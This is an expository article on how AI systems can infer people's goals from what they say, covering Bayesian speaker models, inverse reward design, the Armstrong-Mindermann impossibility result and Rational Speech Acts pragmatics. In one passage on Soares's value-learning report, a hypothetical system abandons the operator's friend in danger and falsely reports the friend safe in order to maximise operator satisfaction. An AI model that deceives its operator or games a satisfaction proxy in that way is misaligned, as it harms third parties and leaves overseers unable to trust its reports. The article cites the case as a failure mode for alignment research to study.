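# Inferring people's goals from what they say about them

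## What it takes to learn goals from what people say

Inferring goals from statements means working out what a person wants from what they say or write about it. Doctors, pollsters and letting agents do this in their work, and psychologists and economists have developed methods for it. It has become a technical problem in artificial intelligence because people now direct many AI systems in ordinary language, and a system that acts on a request has to determine what the request was for. Since goals can't be observed directly, the system has to infer them from the words, which requires some account of how a person's goal shapes what they say.

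A goal, written θ, is what a person wants, whether or not they could put it into words. A statement, written u, is anything they say or write about what they want. Researchers often represent a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good the person considers it. For someone looking for a flat, the rule might add points for quiet and subtract points for rent, and θ would be the weights on quiet and rent. The planner is whatever process, rational or not, turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including speech. The speaker model, written P(u | θ), describes the speech part by giving the probability that a person with a given goal makes a given statement.

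Why bother with speech at all, when one could watch what people do? Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from choices, from stated preferences, which people report in words or ratings, and much research on teaching machines human values has relied on the revealed kind. But as de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, people care about much more than their actions can show. Someone may have firm wishes about her own funeral and never do anything that betrays them, yet she can state them in a sentence. (His own remedy is to infer some of a person's values from others, on the argument that values have a rational structure.)

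### A statement as evidence

The standard way to reason from a statement back to a goal is Bayes' rule:

P(θ | u) ∝ P(u | θ) P(θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person has spoken. It might come from what other people in the same position tend to want. P(u | θ) is the speaker model. P(θ | u) is the posterior, the probability the listener should assign to the goal after hearing the statement. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two terms on the right for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one.

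Suppose a client tells a letting agent, "I want somewhere quiet." The agent considers two possible goals, A (quiet) and B (low rent), and thinks them equally likely. If people with goal A say this with probability 0.8 and people with goal B say it with probability 0.1, multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.05, so A has probability 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. But if people who want low rent dislike mentioning money, and half of them say they want quiet instead, the products become 0.40 and 0.25, and A has probability 0.62. The probability falls because the speaker model changed, even though the client used the same words.

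The figures 0.8 and 0.1 need not add up to one, since they describe different people. Their ratio measures the strength of the evidence, which is 8 to 1 in the first case and 1.6 to 1 in the second. If everybody would say the sentence whatever they wanted, the ratio would be 1 and the sentence would provide no evidence about the client's goal, however sincerely the client meant it. The conclusion also depends on the prior. In a town where only one client in five cares most about quiet, the first speaker model gives A a probability of 0.67 and the second gives it 0.29, so an agent using the first would show the client quiet flats and an agent using the second would show cheap ones.

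An agent who uses 0.1 when the true figure is 0.5 has a misspecified model, which means its assumptions leave out the process that produced the data (here, embarrassment). Listening for longer does not help. If the client makes three such remarks and the agent counts each as independent evidence, the odds on A rise to 512 to 1 under the wrong model, a probability of 0.998, but only to about 4 to 1 under the right one, or 0.80. Even 0.80 is probably too high, because a client who is shy about money the first time is likely to be shy the third time.

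Embarrassment is only one reason that what people say can differ from what they want. People also word things loosely and leave things out. "I want a quick Italian dinner", an example from Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, leaves open pasta or rice, and then red sauce or white. People know themselves imperfectly, and may ask for silence and then find that they hate it. Some goals are unsettled until somebody asks. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) starts from the finding in cognitive science that people construct their preferences during elicitation, when they are prompted to make statements or choices. A request can also rest on a false belief, as when a client asks for the top floor because she wrongly thinks it is the quiet one. And people speak for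 reasons other than to inform. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2020), which *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses as its human baseline, speakers described a cake that deserved one star as "not amazing", which saves face and still conveys some of the truth.

Listeners habitually fill in details that a speaker leaves out, and so do language models. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on a building task in which some instructions left out details. All three inferred the missing details from context, without examples or advice on how to do it. When feedback suggested that the contextual reading was probably wrong for this speaker, Claude kept to it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Some human listeners also kept their reading but became less confident in it, while others began to vary their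 guesses. Evidently, a listener can rely on a model of the speaker that nobody has written down, and that model can be hard to change.

### How alignment research took up the problem

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), an early statement of the problem, is a book-length design for a machine that would treat its programmers' remarks as evidence about its proper goal, never as the definition of it. Yudkowsky uses "Friendly" to describe what the machine ought to aim at. In his numerical example, the machine starts out 90% confident that a course of action X is Friendly. His speaker model assumes that programmers approve of a Friendly X 80% of the time and otherwise almost always keep quiet. If X is unFriendly, they object 90% of the time, keep quiet 9% of the time and approve by mistake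 1% of the time. If a programmer then says that X is Friendly, the machine's confidence rises to 99.86%. If the programmer objects, the machine becomes 99.90% confident that X is unFriendly. If the programmer says nothing, confidence that X is Friendly still rises, to 95.24%. Silence counts as mild approval only because the model assumes that programmers object to an unFriendly X more reliably than they approve of a Friendly one.

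In Yudkowsky's design, the machine gets that speaker model from the programmers, who type in that programmers are reliable. He saw that this was circular. An unreliable programmer can make the same claim, so no amount of reassurance will remove a doubt that the machine has independent reason to hold. A track record is better evidence. If the programmers profess 99% confidence in each of 100 claims and 95 of the claims turn out true, the machine can learn to read "99%" as 95%. That works for claims that somebody can check. But there is no independent record of what a speaker wants against which to check "I want somewhere quiet", and this separates learning goals from ordinary work on the reliability of witnesses.

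*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the problem a more general form. It describes a system that builds a detailed model of the world. The designers label part of this model the "model of the operator", write explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part, and have the system rate outcomes by those preferences. The difficulty is in the extraction rules. In Soares's example, the operator's friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may well be happier with the second option. A system that inferred preferences from the operator's satisfaction would therefore choose that option,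 though most operators would be appalled if they knew the facts.

Soares also asked how a system could act as its operators intend when they have poor introspective access to their own goals. For some requests, such as "do what I would want if I had more time to think", the operators do not yet know what they intend. Every question put to them also affects them in some way. He thought the ability to extract preferences from a model of a person would be critical in the long run, but that quick progress on it would be hard. The report does not give rules for extracting them.

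Even when people write their goals down as formulas, what they want still has to be inferred, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice never thought about and to which her function assigns an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in. They argue that even a written reward function is an observation "demanding its own observation model", meaning a likelihood that connects it to the goal behind it. Their method, inverse reward design, supplies one by treating the function as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind when she wrote it. This is perhaps the most telling early statement of the problem, because a formula has none of the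 vagueness of ordinary speech and can still differ from what its writer wants.

Using a separate observation model for each kind of evidence has since become routine. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning reward functions from several types of feedback at once, has separate likelihoods for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and the moments when a person stops the robot. Its model for ratings assumes only that a 4 is better than a 3, not how much better. *QuickLAP* (2025) has an observation model for spoken corrections to a robot. It assumes that a person compares the robot's behaviour with their own preferences and picks the utterance that, if understood, would shift the robot's reward weights towards theirs. This is a practical use of P(u | θ), but it is generous to speakers, since it assumes that they know what they want, see what the robot is doing and talk only to correct it.

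Training with the wrong observation model can distort what a system learns from feedback. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) measured this for forecasts of events, not people's goals, though the same mechanism applies to both. It started with a language model whose probabilities for a set of outcomes were already accurate, and trained it further on comparative feedback. Such feedback is usually interpreted with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice between two answers as a noisy sign of which one scores higher. Training under this interpretation moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes outside the reference distribution. Training with a likelihood that accounted for how the judge made the comparisons moved at most 1.4 points.

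### Why predicting a person's words is not knowing their goals

Even a very good predictor of people would not make speaker models unnecessary. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the extreme case, which he named the easy goal inference problem. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered the general problem wide open, and thought it very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

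The table gives the probability of each statement in each situation, but it has no column for θ, so it does not give P(u | θ). Suppose an agency knows for certain that 65% of its flat-hunting clients ask for quiet. Half of them might want quiet while the other half want low rent but are shy about money, as in the second speaker model above (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.5 is 0.65). Or about 79% might want quiet while the rest want low rent and speak plainly, as in the first speaker model, which also gives 0.65. Both accounts predict the clients' words equally well, but a client who asks for quiet wants it with probability 0.62 under the second speaker model and 0.97 under the first. Data from more clients would make the 65% figure more precise but would not show which account is right. Seeing which flats the clients end up renting would help, but the agency would then need a model of how people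 choose flats that allows for haste and bad judgement. A later impossibility theorem states this difficulty in general form.

Christiano also argued that an accurate model of a human expert is all a system needs if it only has to perform as well as the expert. To do better, it must separate the expert's mistakes from the behaviour worth keeping, and even a perfectly accurate model only lets it mimic both. Separating them takes an error model, an account of how people fall short of their own goals. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair", where others had treated it as an afterthought. For example, a program that flawlessly predicts that a client who is shy about money will ask for a quiet flat could write her emails for her, but it would not find her the cheap flat she wants.

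The models of human error that Christiano knew of were crude. Some added random noise to the observations of what a person did, and others had the person choose at random with a bias towards better actions. He objected that people are not just rational agents with added noise. He also argued that fitting the data more closely, the usual remedy in machine learning, gives no guidance, because accuracy does not separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. He was not sure that a right answer always exists. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not the kind of goal anyone was looking for, and he suspected that cognitive scientists would eventually conclude that the question is badly defined.

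He did expect ordinary progress in AI to make human behaviour fairly predictable, and he was right. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Binz and colleagues, introduced Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. A critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, grants that Centaur predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. But it argues that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, and that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. The critique is about theories of the mind, but its objection also applies to inferring goals, because Centaur treats a participant's considered choices and slips alike, as responses to predict.

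Christiano allowed that goal inference still works in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He gave driving from one place to another as an example of a task within reach, and designing a city or running a company as examples of tasks probably beyond it. Finding someone a flat is probably closer to driving, provided the agent has noticed that some clients would rather not talk about money.

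## Why no amount of data shows how statements relate to goals

Christiano argued that even a complete table of a person's behaviour would not determine their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. They showed that behaviour alone puts no limit on what the reward function might be. They also argued that preferring simple explanations, the usual response to theorems like this one, does not solve the problem.

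### Every goal fits every record

The proof treats a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. Given R, the planner returns a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation, so p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann put the observer in the best possible position by assuming that it already knows π in full, like the holder of Christiano's table. The observer must still find the pairs of planner and reward function that produce π, which they call compatible pairs. Every reward function R belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives gives p(R) = π. For example, a client who always picks the quiet flat may want quiet and choose well, or she may want low rent and have a planner that picks quiet flats regardless.

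Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so it does no harm if the observer can't detect the doubling. Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen the person in only one environment, and watching them in more environments helps. The ambiguity between planner and reward can remain however many environments the observer sees, because a strange enough planner can explain the person's behaviour in all of them.

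How much damage could a wrong guess do? The usual measure is regret, the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy that the machine actually follows, both scored by the person's true reward function. Write V(π, R) for the value of policy π under R. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the value too, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). If the regret under R is added to the regret under −R, the terms containing π cancel:

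Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = max V(·, R) + max V(·, −R)

Whatever the machine does, its two regrets add up to the same total, so at least one of them is half that total or more. The total is also the regret of the worst possible policy under R. Choosing the R that makes the total largest gives the second theorem: the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

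Suppose a client either scores quiet flats at 1 and lively ones at −1, or the reverse. An agent who picks either kind risks a regret of 2. A flat halfway between, worth 0 on both scales, has a regret of 1 either way, and no choice has a better worst case. The client's record can't help the agent lower this worst-case regret, because it is compatible with both reward functions.

This bound is for the worst case over all reward functions, including ones nobody has ever had. An agent with good prior reasons to think that most clients like quiet will do much better than half on average, but those reasons have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

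### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

A learner that may pick any conceivable explanation can learn nothing, and in most fields the solution is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. By this measure, some of the simplest pairs of planner and reward function are absurd. One combines an indifferent planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere, which describes a person who wants nothing and follows π anyway. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to everything else, which describes a person who wants only to do exactly what she does. A third combines an anti-rational planner, which always takes the lowest-scoring action, with the negative of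 that reward function.

These absurd pairs are short because anyone with a program for a compatible pair, including the true one, can run it to obtain π, then turn π into any of the absurd pairs with a few more lines. So in a reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are never much longer than the simplest compatible pair. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

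If a planner p and a reward function R correctly describe a person, reversing both gives a pair (−p, −R) that predicts the same behaviour. In the reversed pair, the planner seeks the lowest reward and every reward has its sign changed. The two pairs have almost the same program length, so a preference for short programs cannot distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

The rest of the case is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They think the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones because it has to contain detailed facts about bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to count the effect as a bias,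 but a willingness to pay more for better chocolate as a preference.

One critic objected that this proves too much. By the same reasoning, Occam's razor could never separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, since "the laws are that everything happens as it did" is also a short addition to a full history. And the true pair, however complex, might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't apply to the reversed pair. The consequences of a mistake also differ. A physicist who splits the history wrongly can still predict what will happen, but a machine that gets the sign of R wrong will work against a person even though it predicts her perfectly.

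### From actions to speech

The theorems are about actions in general, and the paper does not apply them to statements. Doing so is a short step, since speaking is a kind of action. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has argued that machines should be uncertain about what people want, described requests on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* as "just another kind of behavior". The situations in π can include everything anyone might ask a person, and the actions can include everything the person might reply.

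One speaker model that fits Christiano's table perfectly makes each statement equally likely under every goal. This is the indifferent planner again, and under it nothing people say is evidence of what they want. As with the reversed pair, any speaker model P(u | θ) has a counterpart, P(u | −θ), in which people talk as if they wanted the opposite of what they want. If a listener gives these two models equal weight and starts out thinking θ and −θ equally likely, it will still think them equally likely no matter how much people say.

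Take the sentence "I want to exercise more". At least three kinds of people could say it:

| Speaker | Goal | How the goal produces the sentence | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | To be fit | She says what she wants | A gym membership |
| Approval-seeker | To be well thought of | She says what earns approval | An audience |
| Contrary speaker | To exercise less | He says the reverse of what he wants | An evening on the sofa |

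A few more questions would not distinguish the three speakers, because they would all give the same answers. Asked whether they would still want to exercise if nobody ever found out, all three would say yes. The fitness-seeker would say it because it is true, the approval-seeker because admitting to vanity would lose her approval, and the contrary speaker because he means no. All three would also deny saying the reverse of what they want. Yudkowsky encountered the same circularity when his programmers typed in that programmers are reliable.

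Suppose the listener starts with probabilities of 0.6 for the fitness-seeker, 0.3 for the approval-seeker and 0.1 for the contrary speaker. If all three would give the same answers to every question, no number of questions will change these probabilities. A long interview can rule out speakers who would have answered differently, but it cannot change the relative probabilities of those who remain. To do that, the builder must add an assumption that doesn't come from the answers. For example, assuming that the speaker isn't contrary raises the fitness-seeker to 0.67 and the approval-seeker to 0.33.

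Watching what these people do would normally help, and a later section combines statements with choices. But the theorem still applies, because it covers everything a person does. If the approval-seeker runs alone before dawn, she may be imagining an audience. If the contrary speaker runs too, his planner may reverse his actions as well as his words. These explanations are increasingly far-fetched, and Russell objects that nobody should worry about them.

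### Was Kasparov trying to lose?

Russell accepts that people are far from rational. When Lee Sedol lost at Go to the program AlphaGo, he wanted to win but couldn't find the winning moves. An observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. But Russell denies that preferences are impossible to recover. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says it is logically possible that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, wanted to lose every game he played, that his decisions were so perverse that he kept choosing strong moves, and that he looked happy about winning when he was trying to look unhappy. Every part of the explanation can be reversed without changing the outward behaviour. Russell connects this with what the philosopher Donald Davidson called radical interpretation.

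Russell argues that the flipped account makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a chess player resigns every time he could give checkmate in one move, nobody would say that he really wants to win. Likewise, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal does not secretly prefer coal. Russell therefore proposes an assumption of minimal rationality, which is that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. An observer can start with those cases and work from them to harder ones.

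Armstrong agreed that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, in public and with $700,000 at stake. But he had himself tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, without making it too plain, to encourage her. Sometimes he won anyway, because he couldn't get her to see the trick that was open to her. An observer who saw only the moves couldn't distinguish him from a weak player trying to win. Context distinguishes the two, but a machine doesn't automatically know what the context means. For example, it couldn't tell from the bills themselves that dollars matter more than Monopoly money.

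Russell's position is closer to the theorem than it sounds. He said that the difference was perhaps one of emphasis, and his minimal rationality is the sort of assumption the theorem shows is needed. Its weakness, when inferring goals from statements, is that it depends on what counts as "obvious". Taking the $1,000 is obvious. The obvious thing for someone who wants a cheap flat to say is "I want a cheap flat", but clients who are shy about money don't say it. Minimal rationality rules out the contrary speaker but not the approval-seeker, since for her the approved sentence is the obvious one.

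Russell also pointed out that people do a reasonably good job of inferring each other's preferences all the time. They do, and the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a taste for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions: beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The judgement feels easy for the same reason that recognising a face does, and it is about as hard to write down as a program. (Armstrong later suggested that language models pick up many such assumptions from human text.)

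People's everyday success at inferring goals is good evidence that they share many of these assumptions. It is weaker evidence that the assumptions are right, because people usually check a reading of someone's goals by asking whether it makes sense to others, who share the same assumptions. People also disagree in hard cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

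Looking inside a person's head could reveal their goals, but only to an observer who already knows what the parts of their decision procedure represent. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and calling fits both. If her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she is after the money. If it estimates the odds from Bob's confident manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she is after Bob. To tell which procedure she is using, the observer must know which part of it stands for "likely to win", and that is harder to identify in a brain than in a labelled program.

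### Learning people's biases from data

If assumptions are unavoidable, we can still ask how few are enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from behaviour along with the reward function, without listing the possible biases in advance. They used simulated people so that they would know the true rewards. Each simulated person moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptations they foresaw, looked only a short way ahead, or were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each of these six kinds also had a version that chose noisily, making twelve in all.

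The planner was a neural network that took in a grid and a reward function and returned a policy. Shah and colleagues had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar environments. That still permits the reversed pair, so they also needed one of two other assumptions. In one version, they assumed that the true rewards were known for some tasks, and trained the planner on 7,000 of those before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, they assumed that people are close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the biased behaviour.

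They scored each method by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned, averaged over the twelve kinds of people:

| What the method assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Same planner across tasks, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planner across tasks, people close to optimal | 86.4% |
| People are rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
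| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Same planner across tasks and nothing more | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. Without a further assumption, the network learned a planner and a reward function that together reproduced the behaviour, but the reward function on its own was close to worthless. Shah explained on the podcast AXRP that one would expect a score near zero from optimising a reward function picked at random. Yet this method was the best at predicting what people would do. With the perfect planners, it predicted 72.4% of their actions on grids with rearranged walls, against 63.6% for the version that assumed they were close to optimal. A builder who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

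The successful versions did better than fixed assumptions, but Shah and colleagues were unenthusiastic about them. A neural network only approximates planning, and the approximation lowered performance about as much as learning raised it. For perfect planners, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. But the exact algorithm assumed that people plan without noise, and it earned 8.7% for people whose only fault was noisy choice. Shah had also expected known rewards to help much more than they did.

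These experiments all used simulated people on small grids, with biases that the experimenters had programmed. Even the assumption of a constant planner is strong for real people, who probably have different biases in different parts of life, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. It seems even stronger for speech, since someone may be evasive about money and blunt about noise. As a rough counterpart to known rewards, a researcher can assign goals to volunteers ("you want the cheapest flat") and record what they say. Learning a speaker model this way also requires assuming that people talk about assigned goals as they would about their own.

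A person's errors can reveal her preferences to an observer who models those errors correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steers away from a hole whatever she prefers, so her path reveals nothing about her preferences. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes best, so an observer who knows about her optimism learns more from her path than from the rational person's.

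### Choosing assumptions and writing them down

Normative assumptions often enter a system unstated, through the list of planners it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann re-examined earlier work by Evans and colleagues, which inferred people's tastes in restaurants from their routes through a simulated town and allowed for several kinds of irrationality. The method worked well partly because its list had six planners, none of them anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann did not mean this as a criticism, since some such restriction is necessary. But a builder who writes the restrictions down can see what they imply, and other people can dispute them. Three candidates for these normative assumptions come up often.

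The most common assumption is that people are roughly rational, so they are more likely to do or say what serves their goals than what works against them. This rules out both the indifferent planner and the contrary speaker, but it also forces the builder to interpret a person's consistent mistakes as things that person wants. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that she misjudged the time. A model that allows only for random error can't reach that conclusion, or distinguish her from someone who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. To apply the assumption to speech, the builder also has to specify why people talk. The approval-seeker's sentence is evidence of a wish to be fit if people talk only to inform, but much weaker evidence if they also talk to impress.

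A builder might also assume that expressed regret marks a mistake. Then the student's "I should have started sooner" shows that starting late was a mistake, and Kasparov's anger after a defeat counts against the idea that he wanted to lose. This assumption favours the later self's judgment over the earlier self's behaviour, which is not always right. People regret sensible bets that turned out badly, and some regret a good holiday when the bill arrives. Regret can also be for show, so the person may still be the approval-seeker described earlier.

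The assumption that sincere reports are usually true is the most useful one for learning goals from statements, but it also requires the most from the builder, who needs a way to recognise sincerity without already knowing the goal, and a figure for "usually". Suppose there are only two possible goals, equally likely beforehand. If sincere reports are right 90% of the time, the odds after a sincere report are 9 to 1 in favour of the stated goal. If they are right 60% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2. No number of sincere reports can show which figure is correct unless some other assumption determines the goals of at least some of the speakers. The figure surely also varies with the subject, since people can report more reliably that they want tea than that they want to change career.

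The three assumptions can also conflict. Suppose someone says on Sunday that she wants to exercise more, stays at home on Monday, and says on Tuesday that she was glad of the rest. Under rough rationality, Monday's choice suggests that she preferred to stay in, and she expressed no regret on Tuesday that would override that inference. But Sunday's report, if it was sincere, suggests that she wanted to exercise. A builder who adopts all three assumptions has to decide which takes priority when they conflict, and the person's behaviour doesn't show which one should.

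## Choosing a model of how people word what they want

After choosing normative assumptions, a builder still has to turn them into a speaker model by deciding how likely people with each goal are to say each thing. Assuming that people are roughly rational doesn't settle this. A traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" may want only that ticket, or she may also be telling the agent that she likes JetBlue so that she won't have to ask next time. Both are rational ways to talk, but they call for different inferences.

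Researchers have mainly used three speaker models. In a literal model, people say things that are true of their goals, and what they leave out carries no information, so a literal listener keeps every goal that the statement is true of. In an action-centred model, the words only identify an action. The listener works out which flight the traveller means and then infers her goals from that flight, as if she had clicked on it without speaking. In a pragmatic model, people choose words that will help the listener recognise their goal, so a pragmatic listener also draws inferences from the speaker's choice of this statement over others.

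The JetBlue request comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), by Lin, Fried and colleagues. The flight in that example is also expensive. An action-centred listener, going by the flight alone, would suspect that the traveller likes expensive JetBlue flights. But she could have called it "the expensive flight" and didn't, so the airline is probably what matters to her. She may still prefer cheap flights, other things being equal.

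### From a literal listener to a pragmatic one

Most pragmatic models use the Rational Speech Acts framework (RSA), which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It puts into equations an idea of the philosopher Paul Grice, that listeners interpret people on the assumption that they are trying to communicate helpfully. The framework starts with a literal listener, L₀:

L₀(θ | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(θ) P(θ)

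The term ⟦u⟧(θ) is 1 if statement u is true of goal θ and 0 if it is false. L₀ therefore discards the goals that the statement rules out and leaves the others in their prior proportions. The speaker, S₁, chooses among the available statements with that listener in mind:

S₁(u | θ) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(θ | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of making the statement, such as the effort of a longer sentence. If every statement costs the same, the speaker's chance of choosing one is proportional to L₀(θ | u) raised to the power α, so speakers favour statements that would lead a literal listener to the right goal. S₁ is a speaker model, and the pragmatic listener, L₁, puts it into Bayes' rule:

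L₁(θ | u) ∝ S₁(u | θ) P(θ)

The rationality parameter α sets how strongly speakers favour more informative statements. They choose almost at random among true statements when α is close to 0, and nearly always choose the most informative one when it is large.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the stock example "I ate some of the cookies". The sentence is literally true even if the speaker ate all of them. But a speaker who had eaten them all could have been more precise by saying so, so the listener concludes that some are left.

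The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose a traveller wants either a cheap flight (goal 1) or a cheap and direct one (goal 2), and the listener thinks the two goals are equally likely. She can say "cheap", which is true of both goals, or "direct", which is true only of goal 2. She says "cheap".

The literal listener stays at 50/50, since the statement rules out neither goal. The pragmatic listener works out how likely each kind of traveller was to say "cheap". A traveller with goal 1 can truthfully say only "cheap", so she says it with probability 1. A traveller with goal 2 can truthfully say either "cheap" or "direct". A literal listener would give her goal a probability of 0.5 after hearing "cheap" and 1 after hearing "direct". If α is 1, she chooses between them in the ratio 0.5 to 1, so she says "cheap" a third of the time. The odds on goal 1 are then 1 to 1/3, so its probability is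 0.75. If α is 2, the ratio becomes 0.25 to 1, she says "cheap" a fifth of the time, and the probability of goal 1 is 0.83. If α is 5, that probability is 0.97.

As α approaches 0, the probability of goal 1 falls only to 0.67, because even a traveller who picks at random among true statements says "cheap" less often when another statement is also true. A literal listener's answer of 50/50 is right only if travellers with either goal say "cheap" equally often, so it also relies on an assumption about speakers, although nobody has to write that assumption down.

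The pragmatic figure also depends on which other statements the builder thinks the traveller could have made. At α = 1, the probability of goal 1 rises from 0.75 to 0.83 if she could also have said "cheap and direct" with no extra effort. If instead mentioning stops takes some effort, entered in the formula as a penalty of 0.69, the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.67, even though she used the same word in every case. Nobody has a full list of what a person might have said in real speech, so the builder has to choose which alternatives to include.

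### When the traveller forgot about stops

The inference from "cheap" assumes that the traveller considered saying "direct" and decided against it. If she didn't think about stops while typing, she would have said "cheap" whichever goal she had, so the word is no evidence about stops and the right probability for goal 1 is 0.5. The pragmatic listener assigns it 0.75 or 0.83 and may well book her a connection she will hate.

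Repetition makes this worse, as it did with the client who was shy about money. With α = 1, three such requests raise the odds on goal 1 to 27 to 1, when they should still be even. A literal listener avoids this error, but it also learns nothing when a careful traveller leaves out "direct" because she doesn't mind stopping.

A builder can add forgetting to the speaker model. If travellers with goal 2 forget about stops half the time and otherwise choose their words as the α = 1 speaker does, they say "cheap" two-thirds of the time, and the probability of goal 1 is 0.60. But the builder can't estimate the rate of forgetting from the requests, because they look the same whether travellers forgot about stops or don't mind them.

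People also leave things out because the listener can recover them from shared context, as *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) points out. If a traveller has flown direct on every trip her agent has booked, she probably won't mention that she wants a direct flight. RSA can represent this if the prior includes their shared history. If both of them know that there is a 90% chance she wants a direct flight, hearing "cheap" raises the agent's probability for goal 1 only from 0.10 to 0.19. A new agent who starts from even odds would raise it to 0.75. *Inferring the Unspoken* studies how a robot could learn this kind of history from a few examples of one person's behaviour and use it to fill in her incomplete instructions in new settings.

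### Requests for flights

Lin and colleagues tested how much a request reveals beyond the flight it picks out. They paired workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a booking game. One player was the assistant, and the other was the customer, who received secret weights on eight flight features, such as carrier and price. Each round showed three flights, and in the first round the customer described the best one. In later rounds the assistant could book a flight unaided or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking lost 20, so customers had a reason to say things that would still be useful when the flights changed.

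The resulting dataset, FlightPref, has 2,568 utterances from 813 games. Some apply only to the flights on the screen ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others state a general preference ("anything but american"). Many, such as "one stop that is short", do a bit of both.

To handle this mixture, Lin and colleagues combined two accounts of the speaker:

P(u | θ, M) = w · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − w) · P_reward(u | θ)

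θ is the customer's weights, and M is the set of flights on the screen. P_action assumes that she finds the best flight and then chooses words that would lead a listener to book it. P_reward assumes that she describes her preferences, whatever flights are on offer. w, which Lin and colleagues call "nearsightedness", is how much she cares about the current booking compared with later ones. (They write it as α, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter in RSA.) The model is purely action-centred when w is 1 and uses only the description when w is 0. Lin and colleagues set w to 0.5 for the combined model.

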